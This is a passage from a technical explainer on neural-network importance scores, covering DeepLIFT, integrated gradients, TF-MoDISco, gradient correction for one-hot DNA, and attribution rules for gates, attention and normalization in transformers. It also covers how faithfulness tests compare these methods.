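The sum is 0 for a reference of zeros and 1.8 for the background frequencies, so the choice of reference can change the sign of a score. If the position held an A, its score would be 1 against zeros, because an A raises the output relative to no letter, and 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 against the background, because it lowers the output relative to a typical letter. If all four multipliers were 3, the output would not depend on which letter was there, but every letter would still score 3 against zeros. Against the background, every letter would score 0.

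### Hypothetical scores and TF-MoDISco

The formula also gives scores for letters that are not in the sequence. A hypothetical contribution score estimates the score a letter would receive if it were present at a position. With the background reference, the hypothetical scores in the example are −0.8 for A, 0.2 for C, 2.2 for G and −0.8 for T. G is the letter present, so its hypothetical score is also its actual score. For gradient × input, the hypothetical scores are the four derivatives.

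These scores take no extra passes through the network, because they reuse the multipliers of the actual sequence. They are therefore estimates, since a different letter might change the multipliers. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) compares them to an autocomplete function, because they reveal which pattern the network detected in a stretch of DNA even if the sequence matches it imperfectly.

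TF-MoDISco is a program that combines the scores of many sequences into a list of motifs. It starts from importance scores because, as the first section explained, a network may spread a motif over many units and layers. The main steps are as follows:

1. It adds up the scores in a short window that slides along each sequence, and keeps the windows whose totals are too large to be noise. To estimate the noise, it uses scores from shuffled sequences or fits a curve to the small scores. It widens each selected window slightly and calls the result a seqlet.
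2. If the network has several outputs, it groups seqlets by which outputs they raise or lower.
3. It compares the seqlets in each group, trying different alignments and both strands of the DNA.
4. It clusters similar seqlets, aligns the members of each cluster and averages them to get a motif.
5. It trims the motifs, splits clusters that contain two different patterns, merges near-duplicates and dissolves clusters that are too small.

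The third step compares seqlets using both their actual and hypothetical scores. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues found that this gave better results than using the actual scores alone. GATA1, which binds both GATAA and GATTA, shows why this might help. At the fourth letter, one site has an actual score only for A and the other only for T. If the network accepts either letter, the hypothetical scores for A and T will be high at both sites, so the two seqlets will look alike.

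TF-MoDISco doesn't use ordinary correlation to compare individual seqlets, because one large score can dominate it. Instead it uses a measure called continuous Jaccard similarity:

similarity(u, v) = Σ sign(uᵢ) · sign(vᵢ) · min(|uᵢ|, |vᵢ|) / Σ max(|uᵢ|, |vᵢ|)

For example, take the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). A second list has the same 4 but zeros everywhere else, and a third has a zero in place of the 4 but matches at the other six positions. The second list has a correlation of 0.98 with the first, and the third has 0.87, so the list that matches at only one position ranks higher. The Jaccard similarities are 4/11 and 7/11, which reverses the order.

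The quality of the scores limits the quality of the motifs. In *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics*, Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) ran TF-MoDISco on DeepLIFT scores averaged over references, using simulated and experimental data. TF-MoDISco recovered many of the relevant motifs, but also returned duplicates and patterns that matched no relevant motif. They blame both noisy scores and fragile clustering, and report that recovering the motifs typically takes more than ten times as long as training the network. Their paper promotes a rival approach, a network whose first layer learns motifs that one can read directly. Nagai and colleagues still describe TF-MoDISco in their 2026 review as a way to find recurring patterns across sequences.

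### Gradients that point off the simplex

One source of noise in the scores is one-hot encoding itself. The four numbers at each position of a real sequence add up to 1. The points with this property and no negative values form a simplex, which for four letters is a solid tetrahedron with one letter at each corner. It occupies only three of the four dimensions. All training data lie on it, so a network can compute anything for inputs whose four numbers add up to 0.9 or 1.1 without affecting its accuracy on real DNA. The gradient, however, has four components, and part of it may describe how the output changes in the direction that leaves the simplex.

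Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, proposed removing this part. The direction perpendicular to the simplex raises all four slots equally, so its unit vector is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1). If G is the gradient at one position and μ is the mean of its four components, the part of G along n is

(G · n) n = ½(G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T) · ½(1, 1, 1, 1) = μ(1, 1, 1, 1)

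Subtracting this vector leaves the corrected gradient:

corrected G_b = G_b − μ, for each letter b

The correction therefore only requires subtracting the mean of the four bases' derivatives at each position. If the derivatives are 1, 2, 4 and 1, their mean is 2 and the corrected values are −1, 0, 2 and −1.

The angle between the gradient and the simplex measures how much of the gradient the correction removes. Its sine is G · n divided by the length of G. In this example the sine is 4/√22, or 0.85, so the angle is about 59 degrees. At 60 degrees, three quarters of the gradient's squared length is perpendicular to the simplex.

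Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 synthetic sequences of 200 bases. Half contained three to five motifs from a core set belonging to five proteins, and the other half contained motifs from a larger pool that was unlikely to produce such combinations. They trained four convolutional networks to tell the two classes apart, each from 50 random initializations. Because they had planted the motifs, they could measure how closely the scores matched them and how well the scores separated motif letters from the rest. The correction consistently improved saliency maps. It also improved integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients (integrated gradients averaged over several references).

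In each map, about 5–15% of positions had an angle above 60 degrees, 10–20% above 45 degrees and 20–40% above 30 degrees. Majdandzic and colleagues note that most angles centre on zero, and conclude that the functions the networks learn largely align with the simplex. This seems generous, because the angles are not clearly smaller than those expected from random derivatives. If the four derivatives were independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the angle would exceed 60 degrees about 6% of the time, 45 degrees 18% of the time and 30 degrees 39% of the time. Majdandzic and colleagues also found that networks with larger random starting weights had more of their gradient off the simplex, which fits the idea that training leaves the off-simplex part largely unchanged.

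They repeated the analysis on networks that predict where ten real proteins bind. They had no ground truth for these networks, so they used the average saliency map of 50 networks instead. The correction brought the maps of single networks closer to this average, especially where the angles were large. This is good evidence that the correction removes random differences between networks, but an error that all 50 networks share would also be in the average.

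### An earlier version of the correction

The 2016 paper on DeepLIFT by Shrikumar and colleagues already contained a closely related step. A first-layer unit has four weights for each position it reads. They subtracted the mean of the four weights from each one and added the mean to the unit's bias. Weights of 1, 2, 4 and 1 become −1, 0, 2 and −1, and the bias rises by 2. A G now adds 2 to the sum instead of 4, but the bias makes up the difference, so the network's output is the same for every real sequence. They warned that without this step, the scores at some positions could be systematically too high or too low compared with others.

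Normalizing the first-layer weights and subtracting the mean from the finished map give identical results for an ordinary gradient at a real sequence, because once the four weights of every first-layer unit add up to zero, so do the four derivatives. The results differ when gradients are taken at other inputs. SmoothGrad, for example, adds noise that partly points off the simplex. Normalizing the weights removes the effect of that part on the network. Subtracting the mean does not, because SmoothGrad has already computed the gradients at inputs unlike those the network was trained on.

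Normalization also makes a reference of zeros equivalent to 0.25 in every slot, because a first-layer unit's value on an all-zero input becomes its average over the four letters. In the formula for one position, a reference of 0.25 subtracts the plain mean of the multipliers, as the correction does, while a reference of background frequencies subtracts a weighted mean. When the contributions of all four slots are added up, any reference whose slots sum to 1 cancels a constant added to all four multipliers, but a reference of zeros does not.

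Subtracting the plain mean is therefore both a correction and a convention. In the example, the plain mean is 2 and the mean weighted by background frequencies is 1.8, and subtracting either one removes the effect of such a constant. Nagai and colleagues mention a more general family of remedies, called gauge fixing, in which one chooses a convention for separating effects that the data alone cannot separate.

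### What the correction leaves in place

Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying the correction, since they rarely saw it make a map look worse, but they stress that it does not fix other kinds of noise. The correction can have little effect even at a large angle, because many large angles occur where all the scores are low. It changes the scores most where the four derivatives are all positive or all negative.

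The correction also keeps any effects within the simplex, where real sequences occupy only the corners. It therefore does not correct for the mixtures of letters that integrated gradients passes through between two sequences. Networks can behave unexpectedly on such inputs, according to the slides of NVIDIA's *Understanding genome regulation with interpretable deep learning*.

In silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction because it runs the network only on real sequences, which are all at corners of the simplex, so the network's outputs elsewhere don't affect it. The correction also doesn't change the fast estimate of mutation effects that Sasse and colleagues tested, because that estimate is a difference between two derivatives at the same position, and the mean cancels out.

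### References for text

Letter frequencies can't serve as a reference for text models, and shuffling the words works poorly for many tasks. A shuffled film review still contains words like "terrible", so a network that mostly counts positive and negative words would give nearly the same output for the review and the reference. Most users instead replace each word with a vector meant to represent the absence of a word.

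Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros as the reference. It doesn't correspond to any word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero naturally represents a complete lack of importance. But *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no discernible pattern in the integrated gradients of a question-answering model, and suggested that the zero reference was the main cause.

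Another common choice is the padding token, the filler that programs add to make texts equally long. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes it as the usual reference. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that the padding token's vector is untrained, so it may lie close to some words and far from others. If it were close to "excellent", that word would get a low score just because the two vectors were close.

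He prefers the mask token as the reference. Models such as BERT are trained to predict words that a mask token has replaced, so the token often appears in place of all kinds of words during training. In his tests on three such models and three sets of film reviews, integrated gradients improved greatly when he used mask tokens instead of padding. Discretized integrated gradients, which moves from the reference to each word through other real words, had outperformed ordinary integrated gradients in earlier work, but it did worse when both used the mask token.

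The mask token also tends to give a more neutral output than padding. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference with an output near zero, because the scores then add up to roughly the prediction. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that, for references of 25 to 100 tokens, a model's output was between 0.05 and 0.08 with masks and between 0.69 and 1.12 with padding. For a single token, the two outputs were almost the same, at 1.36 and 1.40. But a near-zero output isn't enough to make a reference good. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a microscope picture altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero. Scores computed against that picture would contain traces of the alteration.

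Masking a word can also understate its importance. A model trained to fill in missing words may recover a predictable word from its neighbours, so the word could get a low score even though the prediction depends on its meaning.

Some tokens should stay the same in the reference. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compared zeros, masks, padding and the mean of all word vectors as references for a model that rates how goal-directed a text is. Each reference kept the tokens that mark the start and end of the text, so these tokens scored zero and all the credit went to the words.

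Enguehard's own method masks only the word it is scoring. It computes integrated gradients from that masked sentence to the full sentence, and repeats this for each word. The intermediate inputs stay closer to the original meaning, but each word has its own reference, so the scores no longer add up to a single difference in output. The computation also grows with the number of words. Results were similar with masks and padding.

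Models that generate text one word at a time, such as GPT-2, generally have no mask token. Enguehard suggests using padding instead, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that neither padding nor zeros are suitable, because these models never learned to treat them as missing information. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists two other candidates, the average word vector and the token for unknown words. The average has the same drawback as background frequencies in DNA, because the model was never trained on such a blend.

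One can also use real words sampled from other texts as the reference and average the scores over many samples, as with shuffled DNA. The model can process every such reference, although random words rarely form a sensible sentence. The meanings of the sampled words also affect the scores. Compared with a sample that contains "awful", even a neutral word such as "film" may get a positive score, so one needs enough samples for these effects to average out.

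## How are gates, attention and normalization handled?

The Linear and Rescale rules cover weighted sums and functions of a single input, which is enough for most of the convolutional networks in the earlier sections. Recurrent networks and transformers also multiply two values that both depend on the input, and transformers contain softmax functions and normalization layers. A backward-pass method needs additional rules for these operations. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues listed applying DeepLIFT to recurrent networks as an open question, although their 2016 paper already contained a rule for products.

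### Gates

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. In a common design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), each memory value c changes at every step as follows:

c_new = f · c_old + i · g

Here g is new information, and f and i are gates. A gate is a sigmoid output between 0 and 1 that controls how much of another value gets through. The Linear rule covers the addition, but each product has two inputs that can both change.

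For a product y = a · b with reference values a⁰ and b⁰, the difference from reference is

Δy = b⁰Δa + a⁰Δb + ΔaΔb

The first term comes from a alone and the second from b alone, while the last exists only because both changed. Shrikumar and colleagues divide the last term equally:

C(a, y) = Δa · (b⁰ + ½Δb)

C(b, y) = Δb · (a⁰ + ½Δa)

Suppose a gate a rises from 0.5 to 1 and the value b it controls rises from 0 to 2, so their product rises from 0 to 2. The gate contributes 0.5 × (0 + 1) = 0.5 and the value contributes 2 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.5, which add up to 2. Multiplying each input's derivative by its difference from reference instead gives 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the gate and 1 × 2 = 2 for the value. These add up to 3 because this method counts the joint term, ΔaΔb = 1, twice.

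Other divisions of the joint term would also give the right total. Shrikumar and colleagues call theirs only a viable choice, though it matches the Shapley values. The gate adds 0 if it changes before the value and 1 if it changes afterwards, for an average of 0.5. Integrated gradients also gives 0.5 to the gate and 1.5 to the value.

Gates can saturate too. If the input to the gate's sigmoid rises from 0 to 6, the gate rises from 0.5 to 0.998, where the sigmoid's derivative is only 0.0025. Gradient × difference then assigns that input a score of 6 × 0.0025 × 2 = 0.03. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule passes the gate's whole contribution of about 0.5 to the same input. Shrikumar and colleagues present this as an advantage of DeepLIFT for recurrent networks, but their 2016 experiments used only convolutional networks.

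Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) often uses a simpler rule for gates, which assigns all the relevance of a product to the value and none to the gate. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) call it the signal-take-all rule in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. This rule ignores whatever controls the gate. Suppose a network reads "not good", and "not" closes the gate through which "good" would enter the memory. The gate falls from 0.5 to 0, the value rises from 0 to 2, and the product stays at 0, so LRP passes no relevance back to either word. DeepLIFT's product rule gives −0.5 to the gate and 0.5 to the value, which shows both the positive word and its suppression.

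### Attention and saturation

A transformer processes all the tokens of a text at once, where a token is a word or part of a word. It uses attention to move information between them. From each token's vector, it computes three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update one token, it compares that token's query q with the key of every token k, converts the resulting scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values:

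sₖ = q · keyₖ / √d, a = softmax(s), output = Σ aₖ · valueₖ

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. Attention contains two products, query times key and attention weight times value, with a softmax between them.

The softmax saturates when one score is much higher than the rest. With two keys whose scores are 6 and 0, the first weight is e⁶/(e⁶ + 1), or 0.998. Lowering the first score to 0 reduces this weight to 0.5, a fall of 0.498. But the derivative at a score of 6 is about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015. The gradient greatly overestimates the effect of raising the score from 0 back to 6. The derivative at 0 is 0.25, so the predicted rise is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, although the weight cannot exceed 1.

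A softmax consists of exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, so the existing DeepLIFT rules can be applied to it step by step. The result is right when only one score differs from its reference, but it can be absurd when several do. Suppose there are two scores and both rise from 0 to 6, so the first weight is 0.5 before and after. The Shapley values of the two scores for this weight are 0.498 and −0.498. The Linear, Rescale and product rules give about 50 and −50, which also add up to 0 but are a hundred times too large for a weight that can only vary between 0 and 1. They are so large because the rules divide credit in proportion to the changes in the exponentials, which rise from 1 to 403.

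### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied saturated attention while working on a related problem, finding which components inside a language model cause a given behaviour. The direct method, activation patching, runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single internal value with the value from another prompt, and measures the change in the output. It resembles in silico mutagenesis, but it changes values inside the network and takes even more computation. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron values to test, and each needs its own forward pass.

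Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference in each value between the two prompts by the gradient with respect to that value, so it amounts to gradient × input with the second prompt as the reference. The method can miss important queries and keys when attention is saturated.

The improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights with the new query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

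effect ≈ Σ (aₖ′ − aₖ) · ∂L/∂aₖ

Here aₖ and aₖ′ are the weights before and after the replacement, and L is the measured output. In the example with two keys, suppose the derivatives of L are 3 for the first weight and −1 for the second. Lowering the first score from 6 to 0 changes the weights by −0.498 and 0.498, so the estimated effect is −0.498 × 3 + 0.498 × (−1) = −1.99. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of −0.06.

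Applying the correction to all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. Kramár and colleagues compared the estimated and true rankings of attention components in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and found that most of the reduction in missed components came from this correction.

Like the Rescale rule, AtP* replaces a derivative with a finite change, but only for the softmax, so later layers can still saturate. It also changes one query or key at a time, so, like in silico mutagenesis, it can miss redundant information. If two tokens carry the same information and attention can shift from one to the other, neither key appears important.

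A second correction in AtP* deals with cancellation. A component may raise the output directly and lower it through a later layer, and a small error in either estimate can make the total appear close to zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. They then check the highest-ranked components by actual patching.

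### DeepLIFT for BERT

In *Whatcha lookin' at?*, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019) applied DeepLIFT to BERT, a transformer they used to find answers to questions in a paragraph. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are copies of the attention calculation with their own weights. They explained the outputs for the most probable first and last words of the answer.

They had to write DeepLIFT's backward pass themselves because PyTorch could not attach hooks (functions that let a program intervene in the backward pass) to modules as complex as BERT's. They also changed the propagation algorithm to save memory. They do not state how they treated products or the softmax, so a reader cannot check whether the contributions satisfy summation-to-delta.

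For a question about when Beyoncé became popular, the high scores were on separator tokens and punctuation in the first layers, and on the answer, "late 1990s", at the output. Arkhangelskaia and Dutta interpret the scores as the amount of attention each token receives, but the scores measure contribution, and a token with a large attention weight can still contribute little if its value vector barely affects the output.

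### Fixed attention weights and normalization

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) treats the attention weights from the forward pass as constants, so no relevance passes through the softmax. Attention then becomes a weighted sum of the value vectors, which receive all the relevance. This is the signal-take-all rule with the attention weight as the gate.

Their reason is that gradient × input does not preserve the total relevance in a transformer. A token affects an attention head's output through its value, query and key. Gradient × input can count the same product once for each factor, so some heads may get too much or too little credit.

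Normalization has a more severe effect on the total. A normalization layer (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of a group of values from each value and divides by their standard deviation:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(variance + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Networks usually apply a learned scale and shift afterwards. The values 3 and 1 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become 1 and −1 if we ignore ε. Any two values become 1 and −1 if the first is larger, so the derivatives are zero and gradient × input gives both values a score of 0.

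The same thing happens with longer lists, because multiplying all the values by the same factor leaves the normalized values unchanged. Ali and colleagues proved that gradient × input multiplies the total relevance by ε/(variance + ε) at such a layer. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the relevance remains.

They fix this by treating the standard deviation as a constant. In the example, the first output becomes (x₁ − x₂)/2, so its derivatives are ½ and −½. The inputs 3 and 1 then get scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 1.

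Both changes are easy to program. PyTorch's *detach* command makes the backward pass treat a value as a constant. A programmer detaches the attention weights and the standard deviations, then computes gradient × input as usual. According to Ali and colleagues, this is at least as fast as the unmodified calculation.

The resulting scores reflect where the model attended, but not why. In a question-answering model, the word "when" might cause a head to attend to a date. The date would then get credit for the information it supplied, but "when" would get none for directing attention to it. Similarly, one very large value in a normalization layer can shrink all the others by raising the standard deviation, but the large value's score does not include this effect.

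### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that stopping relevance at the softmax does not solve the problem of explaining nonlinear operations. Their method also treats the standard deviation as a constant, but it passes relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys. At each product, it gives half the relevance to each factor. At the softmax, it uses a linear approximation:

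R(sₖ) = sₖ · (R(aₖ) − aₖ · Σ R(aⱼ))

Here R(sₖ) is the relevance of score k, and R(aₖ) is the relevance of its attention weight. The total relevance of the scores generally differs from that of the weights. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is appropriate, because a softmax over N scores returns 1/N for each even when all scores are 0. They treat this 1/N output as a hidden bias that absorbs some of the relevance.

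When attention is saturated, AttnLRP assigns nearly all the relevance to the bias. Suppose the attention scores are 6 and 0, and the first attention weight has a relevance of 1 while the second has none. The first score then gets a relevance of 6 × (1 − 0.9975), or about 0.015, and the second gets 0. Like the ordinary gradient, AttnLRP gives the scores almost no relevance here, even though the first key almost completely determines the result. The relevances also change if the same constant is added to every attention score, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. Scores of 3 and −3 produce the same weights as 6 and 0, but each gets a relevance of about 0.007.

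Arras and colleagues showed that AttnLRP is equivalent to gradient × input on a network with a few modified operations:

- For a product a · b, the program computes ½ab with ordinary derivatives and adds a detached copy of ½ab. The output is unchanged, but the derivatives are halved, so each factor gets half the relevance.
- For an activation function g(z), it multiplies z by a detached copy of g(z)/z, which is the LRP slope described earlier.
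- For normalization, it detaches the standard deviation.
- The softmax needs no change, because its AttnLRP rule is already gradient × input.

In timing tests on BERT and Llama models, this version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as LXT, the software that Achtibat and colleagues released.

Neither approach to attention is clearly better. Fixing the weights works for finding which tokens supplied the information, given where the model attended. To explain why it attended there, relevance must also pass to the queries and keys, but a poor approximation of the softmax may add more error than information. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), You, Zeng and colleagues suspect such errors because fixed weights agreed better with the effects of removing single words from short film reviews. In an image test in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a measure of how well the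 scores located objects fell from 0.711 to 0.624 when the full gradient through attention replaced a rule with fixed weights. This is evidence against the plain gradient, but not directly against AttnLRP, which halves the relevance at each product.

### The order of multiplication

Dividing relevance equally at every product has another drawback, which You and colleagues demonstrate with the function y = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4). A program can compute the output of 24 as (2 × 3) × 4 or as 2 × (3 × 4). In the first case, 4 gets half the relevance and the other two share the rest. In the second, 2 gets half. Adding other methods to their example gives the following scores:

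| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal division, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Gradient × input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Setting one input at a time to 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Integrated gradients, reference of zeros | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Shapley values, reference of zeros | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

DeepLIFT's product rule has the same problem. With a reference of zeros it reduces to equal division, so it also gives 6, 6 and 12 or 12, 6 and 6.

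You et al. also tested two networks for handwritten digits that had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the queries, keys and values in a different order. The AttnLRP scores of the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while integrated gradients gave both networks identical scores. The multiplications could be reordered because these networks had no softmax, which comes between the two products in an ordinary transformer. So the experiment shows a flaw in the rule, but not how much it affects the scores of ordinary transformers.

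### When software has no rule

If an operation has no DeepLIFT rule, Captum and similar libraries use its ordinary derivative in the backward pass. The resulting scores can look normal but mix DeepLIFT with gradient × difference. For the gate in the first example, a program without a product rule would return contributions of 1 and 2, which sum to 3, although the output rose by only 2.

Captum's summation-to-delta check would reveal this error of 1. The check is worth running for any network with gates or attention, although it can miss errors in several operations if they cancel in the total.

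LRP software has a similar limitation. LXT replaces the backward calculation of each layer, and its documentation lists the supported models and explains how to add others. The documentation also describes LRP as patented and free only for personal and scientific use. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) describes DynamicLRP, a program that doesn't need separate code for each model. It follows the graph of operations that PyTorch or a similar library records during the forward pass, and processes an operation once relevance has arrived from everything that uses its result. It still needs a rule for each kind of operation, but models can share these rules.

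Integrated gradients needs no special rules because it uses only ordinary derivatives. In the two-key example, as the first score rises from 0 to 6, the derivative of its weight falls from 0.25 to 0.0025. Averaging the derivative over this range and multiplying by 6 gives 0.498, the true change in the weight. For a transformer with an unfamiliar operation, integrated gradients may be easier to justify than a single pass with an unsuitable rule, even though it usually takes 20 to 300 passes.

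## What would show that an importance score is right?

An importance score can be wrong about the data or about the model, and most tests detect only one of these errors. In a model of protein binding, for example, a score is right about the data if it highlights the letters of the sequence that the protein binds, and right about the model if it highlights the letters the network used for its prediction. These are the same letters only if the network has learned the right pattern.

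Suppose a protein binds the word GATAA, and the bound sequences in the training data average 120 Gs and Cs in 200 letters, while the unbound ones average 80. A network could ignore GATAA, count Gs and Cs, and still classify more than 99% of the sequences correctly. If its logit rises by 0.1 for each G or C, as in the section on references, each G or C scores 0.06 against a reference of background letter frequencies, and each A or T scores −0.04. GATAA then totals 0.06 − 4 × 0.04 = −0.10, while a meaningless GCGCG totals 0.30.

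These scores describe the network correctly, even though they miss the binding site. A biologist who compared them with known sites would reject them, although they reveal a fault that can't be seen from the network's accuracy. A program that marked GATAA in every sequence without running the network would pass the same check but would never reveal the fault.

### Planted features

Researchers can bring the two kinds of truth closer together by simulating the data. They generate random sequences, insert motifs at known positions and label each sequence by its motifs. Only the motifs predict the label, so a network that classifies new sequences well must have learned something about them, and high scores outside the motifs are probably errors. The tests on simulated DNA in the next section work this way.

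But high accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses every planted letter. It may recognize a six-letter motif by its first four letters, in which case low scores for the last two are correct. It may also ignore one motif if the others are enough to predict the label.

Knowing everything about a network doesn't always determine the right scores. In the saturating network from the earlier sections, sensitivities of 0 and contributions of 0.5 are both reasonable answers, so anyone who plants features must decide which quantity the scores should match.

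### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test checks the scores against the model without knowledge of the data. It removes features in order of score, highest first, and runs the model after each removal. If the scores are faithful, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Both tests are usually summarized by the area under the output curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

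Take a sequence of five positions with the logit

4 · max(x₁, x₂) + 2x₃ + x₄

where xᵢ is 1 if position i is present and 0 if it is removed. Positions 1 and 2 are redundant, like two copies of a motif when the network needs only one. Position 5 has no effect. The Shapley values are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, while removing one position at a time gives scores of 0, 0, 2, 1 and 0. The table compares these two rankings, with ties broken from left to right, and a third ranking that separates the redundant positions. Each area is the average height of the curve.

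| Order of positions | Logit during deletion | Area | Logit during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (Shapley values) | 7, 7, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2.9 | 0, 4, 4, 6, 7, 7 | 4.9 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2, 5 (single removals) | 7, 5, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 3.3 | 0, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7 | 4.5 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 | 7, 7, 5, 4, 0, 0 | 3.9 | 0, 4, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 5.5 |

The Shapley values do better than single removals on both tests. But the ranking 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 has the best possible insertion area and the worst deletion area of the three rankings. Restoring just one of the redundant positions raises the logit by 4, while lowering it by 4 requires removing both, so no single ranking can be best on both tests when features are redundant.

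The curves also depend only on the order of the scores. If the first position's score were 200 instead of 2, both areas would stay the same. The test by Ancona and colleagues described earlier does check the sizes of the scores, because it compares a group's total score with the effect of removing the group.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A deletion test must replace the features it removes, for example with grey pixels in a photograph or four zeros at a DNA position. The network probably never saw such inputs during training, so its response to them may be arbitrary. The output may fall because the network lost information it needed, or because the edges of a grey patch resemble another object. *Playing the Network Backward* mentions unfamiliar inputs as one reason for choosing each method's main settings by how well the scores locate objects rather than by deletion tests.

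Replacing missing features with more realistic values can change what the test measures. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to fill in a missing feature. The marginal method draws a value without regard to the other features, and the conditional method draws a value that fits them. The two methods agree in general only if the features are independent.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model's output is x₁. At (1, 1), the marginal method replaces x₁ with 0 half the time, so the average output falls from 1 to 0.5, but this uses the input (0, 1), which never occurs in the data. The conditional method draws x₁ from its distribution given x₂ = 1, which always gives 1. The output therefore doesn't change, and the only feature the model uses appears unimportant. The Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 0 with marginal replacement,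 and 0.25 and 0.25 with conditional replacement. Conditional replacement gives x₂ credit because x₂ carries information about x₁ in the data, even though the model doesn't use x₂.

Another solution is to train the model on inputs with missing parts, so that the test inputs are more like its training data. Steerling-8B, the language model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, was trained to reconstruct text in which some tokens had been masked. This approach requires control over the training, which someone explaining an existing DNA network usually doesn't have.

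### Two comparisons on images

In the deletion test described in the section on DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues erased up to 157 pixels from each of 1,000 images to turn one digit into another specific digit. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best among the backward-pass methods.

Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input. Its results were similar with 5 and 10 intervals, so a coarse approximation of the integral probably didn't limit its performance. Guided backpropagation did poorly, and Shrikumar and colleagues suggest this may be because it discards negative gradients.

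Erasing pixels from images of digits partly avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because an erased pixel becomes black like the background, and an 8 without its left side looks like a 3. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both used black as the reference, so the choice of reference doesn't explain why RevealCancel did better than integrated gradients.

*Playing the Network Backward* reports a broader comparison from 2026 on 565 photographs with outlines of the objects. The table shows results for VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier. Two measures use the outlines: how often the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, and what share of the total absolute score falls on it. The third, a deletion test called pixel flipping, replaces about 1% of the image at a time with the mean colour, in order of absolute score. Its result is roughly the average logit as the first fifth of the image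 is replaced.

| Method | Highest pixel on object | Share of score on object | Pixel flipping (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.738 | 0.522 | 10.96 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.782 | 0.533 | 9.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.770 | 0.550 | 11.89 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 0.701 | 0.542 | 9.32 |
| LRP, stabilizer 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.613 | 8.61 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.830 | 0.557 | 12.47 |

DeepLIFT was clearly better than the gradient at pixel flipping, where lower scores are better. Its 95% interval was 8.96 to 9.69, and the gradient's was 10.55 to 11.37. DeepLIFT's highest-scoring pixel was on the object slightly less often than the gradient's, but the intervals overlap (0.664 to 0.738 for DeepLIFT and 0.701 to 0.773 for the gradient). SmoothGrad's flipping interval, 8.85 to 9.63, was also well below the gradient's. This is better evidence for SmoothGrad than the visual judgements in the paper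 that introduced it.

Integrated gradients did worse than the plain gradient at pixel flipping, which may be partly due to the test. The method compared the input with a black image, but the test replaced pixels with the mean colour. The test also ignored the signs of the scores, so it could remove a pixel early for counting strongly against the class, and this may raise the logit.

Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, located objects well but had the worst pixel-flipping result in the table. Localization tests compare the scores with the object's position in the image, but a network may also use the background. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the method proposed in *Playing the Network Backward* placed 71% of its score on the object, compared with 64% for AttnLRP, but AttnLRP did better at pixel flipping, with 6.43 compared with 7.48 (lower is better).

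Small details of a measure can also change which method ranks first. On the transformer, Kernel SHAP's highest-scoring pixel was on the object in 96% of images, more than for any other method. But Kernel SHAP gives every pixel in a block the same score, and the test counted a hit if any pixel in the top block touched the object. Its lead disappeared when the test drew a single pixel from that block instead.

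### Removing features and retraining

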